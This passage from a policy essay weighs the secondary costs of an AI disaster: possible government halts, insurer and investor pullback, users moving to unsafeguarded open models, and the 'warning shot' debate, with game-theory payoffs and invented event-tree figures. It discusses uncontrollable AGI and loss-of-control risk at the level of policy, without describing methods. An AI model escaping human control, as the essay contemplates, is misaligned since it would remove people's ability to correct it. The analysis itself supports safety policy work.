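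The United States has no comparable federal law, but its government can act quickly by other means. Ainauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026), a summary of an article by Russell, says that the White House imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then took both offline. This happened without a mass-casualty event and is good evidence that officials can stop one company's product, but shutting down the whole industry would be much harder.

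Industry planners assume that Democrats in Congress would try to shut down AI after a catastrophe. They think this would be difficult because the economy relies on investment in AI, many open models are already available, and few members understand the technology. A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. But both times Congress mostly spent money to keep businesses going, so they are poor precedents for closing an industry.

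China's government could use its general emergency powers to respond to an AI disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law covers preparation, early warning, rescue and recovery, and suggests using it as a foundation for managing AI risks. The paper defines an AI catastrophe as one with deaths, injuries or property losses at least as great as those of a major natural disaster. By that definition, officials might treat a disaster with 1,000 deaths as an emergency even if nobody understood its cause.

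### Insurers and investors

Businesses might stop using AI without any official order if they could no longer insure it. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each against errors by AI systems, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $150 million. If all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would make them all claim at once, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

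A disaster might convince insurers that they face the second kind of risk. After the attacks of September 11, many American insurers stopped offering terrorism coverage, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses so that they would offer it again. A government could share losses from AI in the same way, which would limit the disruption but also reduce the pressure on businesses to choose safer products.

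Investors could do more damage, because so much money is at stake. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings that year, mostly for AI. A 20% cut would remove $145 billion a year in orders for chips, construction and electrical equipment. Society would lose less than that, because some of the workers and materials would be used elsewhere, but a sudden cut could still cause a recession.

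It would also be hard to tell whether the disaster had caused the cut. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell gives a 75% chance that AI is a bubble that will burst. If he is right, and the burst would have brought the same cut at about the same time, only a quarter of the $145 billion, about $36 billion, is an expected effect of the disaster. Historians could then argue about the disaster's effect on AI as they argue about Three Mile Island's effect on nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before that accident.

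Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public lists existential risks to humanity among its major risk factors, so some investors have already been warned. A disaster would lower Anthropic's share price only to the extent that it was worse, or more likely to happen again, than investors had assumed.

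### Interrupted services and open models

A halt can also harm people who had nothing to do with the disaster. If a regulator switched off one company's models, a hospital that used them to sort urgent scans might be able to move to a rival's within days. If the order covered all advanced models, the hospital would have to find more radiologists. The harm would depend on how much warning the hospital had and whether its staff could still do the work themselves. A regulator could reduce the harm by letting some uses continue under supervision while engineers looked for the fault.

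Some users would turn to open models. Chinese developers in particular give theirs away, as The Economist's briefing explains, and once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor conversations or step in when a user breaks the rules. Suppose that 100 customers of a commercial service want help with an attack, and its safeguards stop 90 of them, so 10 get help. If the government closes the service and 80 of the 100 give up, but the other 20 find an open model without safeguards, the number who get help doubles to 20.

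This depends on open models being good enough for the task. If they are much weaker than the commercial service, the 20 may get advice that doesn't work, and the halt will have made people safer. The gap between the best open models and the best commercial ones therefore matters as much as the number of people who switch.

### Could a disaster prevent a worse one?

People who speak of *warning shots* hope that a limited AI disaster would persuade governments to prevent a far larger one. Russell says one chief executive told him that governments will not act until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards this as the best case, because the alternative is a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. The Economist's editorial *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic* suggests that the best the world can hope for may be a small disaster,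 more like Three Mile Island, that pushes China and the United States towards safety precautions.

On this view, the effect of a backlash that Just Security warns about could be its main benefit. A five-year delay in medical research might lead to many deaths and still be worthwhile if it prevented a disaster that killed many more people. Even a panic among investors could be useful. Russell hopes that a burst bubble would give researchers ten years to redirect AI towards safer designs.

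Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, call it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world respond sensibly. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they suggest that the response might resemble the one to COVID, which most people think governments handled badly. They still want people to prepare so that they can use a warning if one comes.

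Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. Two rivals are racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any mental task better than people. The winner gets nearly everything. If the AGI turns out to be uncontrollable, both rivals suffer the same ruin. In a simplified version, let V be the value of winning, q the chance of ruin and D the cost of ruin to each side. The expected payoffs are

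deploy first: (1 − q) × V − q × D

let the rival deploy first: −q × D

The difference is (1 − q) × V, because D cancels out. Each side therefore prefers to go first whether ruin would cost it $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race, because the winner would still take all.

But D cancels only because the rival is sure to deploy, with the same chance of ruin. If waiting makes it less likely that anyone deploys an unsafe system, D no longer cancels, and a disaster that convinces both sides that D is large could change what they do. A government that stopped both companies would have the same effect. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from an uncontrollable AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. The rivals in that model choose before the race begins, and Tan objects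 that the real race is already underway. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone did, which is some evidence that a joint halt is still possible.

Tan also considers remedies that don't need a disaster. A company would deploy less hastily if it were liable for the harm to both sides (2D in this model) or if the winner had to share the prize. Liability on that scale is difficult to enforce because no company could pay for the ruin of a country.

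### An event tree for an AI disaster

An event tree can combine these arguments. The one below is for a disaster like the biological attack, with 1,000 deaths and a clear link to AI. All the figures are invented. At $8 million per death, the direct harm is $8 billion. Suppose that, if nothing changes, there is a 2% chance over the following decade of a far worse AI disaster that would cost $50 trillion, which gives an expected cost of $1 trillion.

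| Response | Probability | Cost of the response | Cut in the chance of the worse disaster | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting response | 50% | None | None | 0 |
| Targeted pause and checks | 40% | $50 billion | One tenth, worth $100 billion | −$50 billion |
| Broad halt for several years | 10% | $2,000 billion | One half, worth $500 billion | $1,500 billion |

The expected secondary cost is 0.4 × (−$50 billion) + 0.1 × $1,500 billion, or $130 billion, about 16 times the direct harm. All of it comes from the one-in-ten chance of a broad halt, because the targeted pause is a benefit on average.

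The next table shows the expected secondary cost, in billions of dollars, when one assumption changes at a time. If the chance of a broad halt changes, the chance of no lasting response changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a broad halt | 5% | 55 | 20% | 280 |
| Cost of a broad halt | $1,000 billion | 30 | $4,000 billion | 330 |
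| Cut in the chance of the worse disaster from a broad halt | None | 180 | 100% | 80 |
| Cut in the chance of the worse disaster from a targeted pause | None | 170 | 20% | 90 |
| Chance of the worse disaster if nothing changes | 0.5% | 198 | 10% | −230 |

Within these ranges, only the chance of the worse disaster can change whether the public reaction does more harm than good. Above about 4.9%, it does more good on average. Much of the dispute over warning shots therefore depends on how dangerous people already think AI is. Russell says people in the industry put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 50% if they succeed in building AGI. Someone who believes that will regard the backlash as a benefit, whereas a sceptic who puts the chance of the worse disaster near zero will see an expected loss of about $220 billion.

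A high chance of a worse disaster doesn't justify a broad halt if the halt doesn't work. At 10%, the result changes from a benefit of $230 billion to a cost of $20 billion if the halt does nothing to prevent the worse disaster, for instance because development moves to another country. The halt would still sacrifice $2 trillion of benefits.

The tree also fits some disasters better than others. After the faulty update, a regulator might order checks on braking software, but these would do almost nothing to prevent a biological attack or a loss of control over AI. The checks would be worth their cost only if they prevented enough further crashes.

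In the tree, at a 10% chance of the worse disaster, the $230 billion benefit exceeds the $8 billion of direct harm. This would make 1,000 deaths good for the world only if governments would otherwise do nothing, because the checks reduce the danger, and a regulator who ordered them today would get the same benefit without the deaths. At the 2% starting value, the targeted checks are already worth $50 billion more than they cost.

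To decide whether the disaster deserves extra weight, the analyst also needs a tree for an AI accident that kills one person. At the starting values, the large disaster has an expected secondary cost of $130 million per death. If a broad halt were the only lasting response to the small accident, and its net cost were still $1,500 billion, a halt probability of about 1 in 11,500 would give the small accident the same expected secondary cost per death. At a higher probability, 1,000 small accidents would have a larger expected secondary cost than the one large disaster. No one can estimate so small a probability from the few AI accidents so far.
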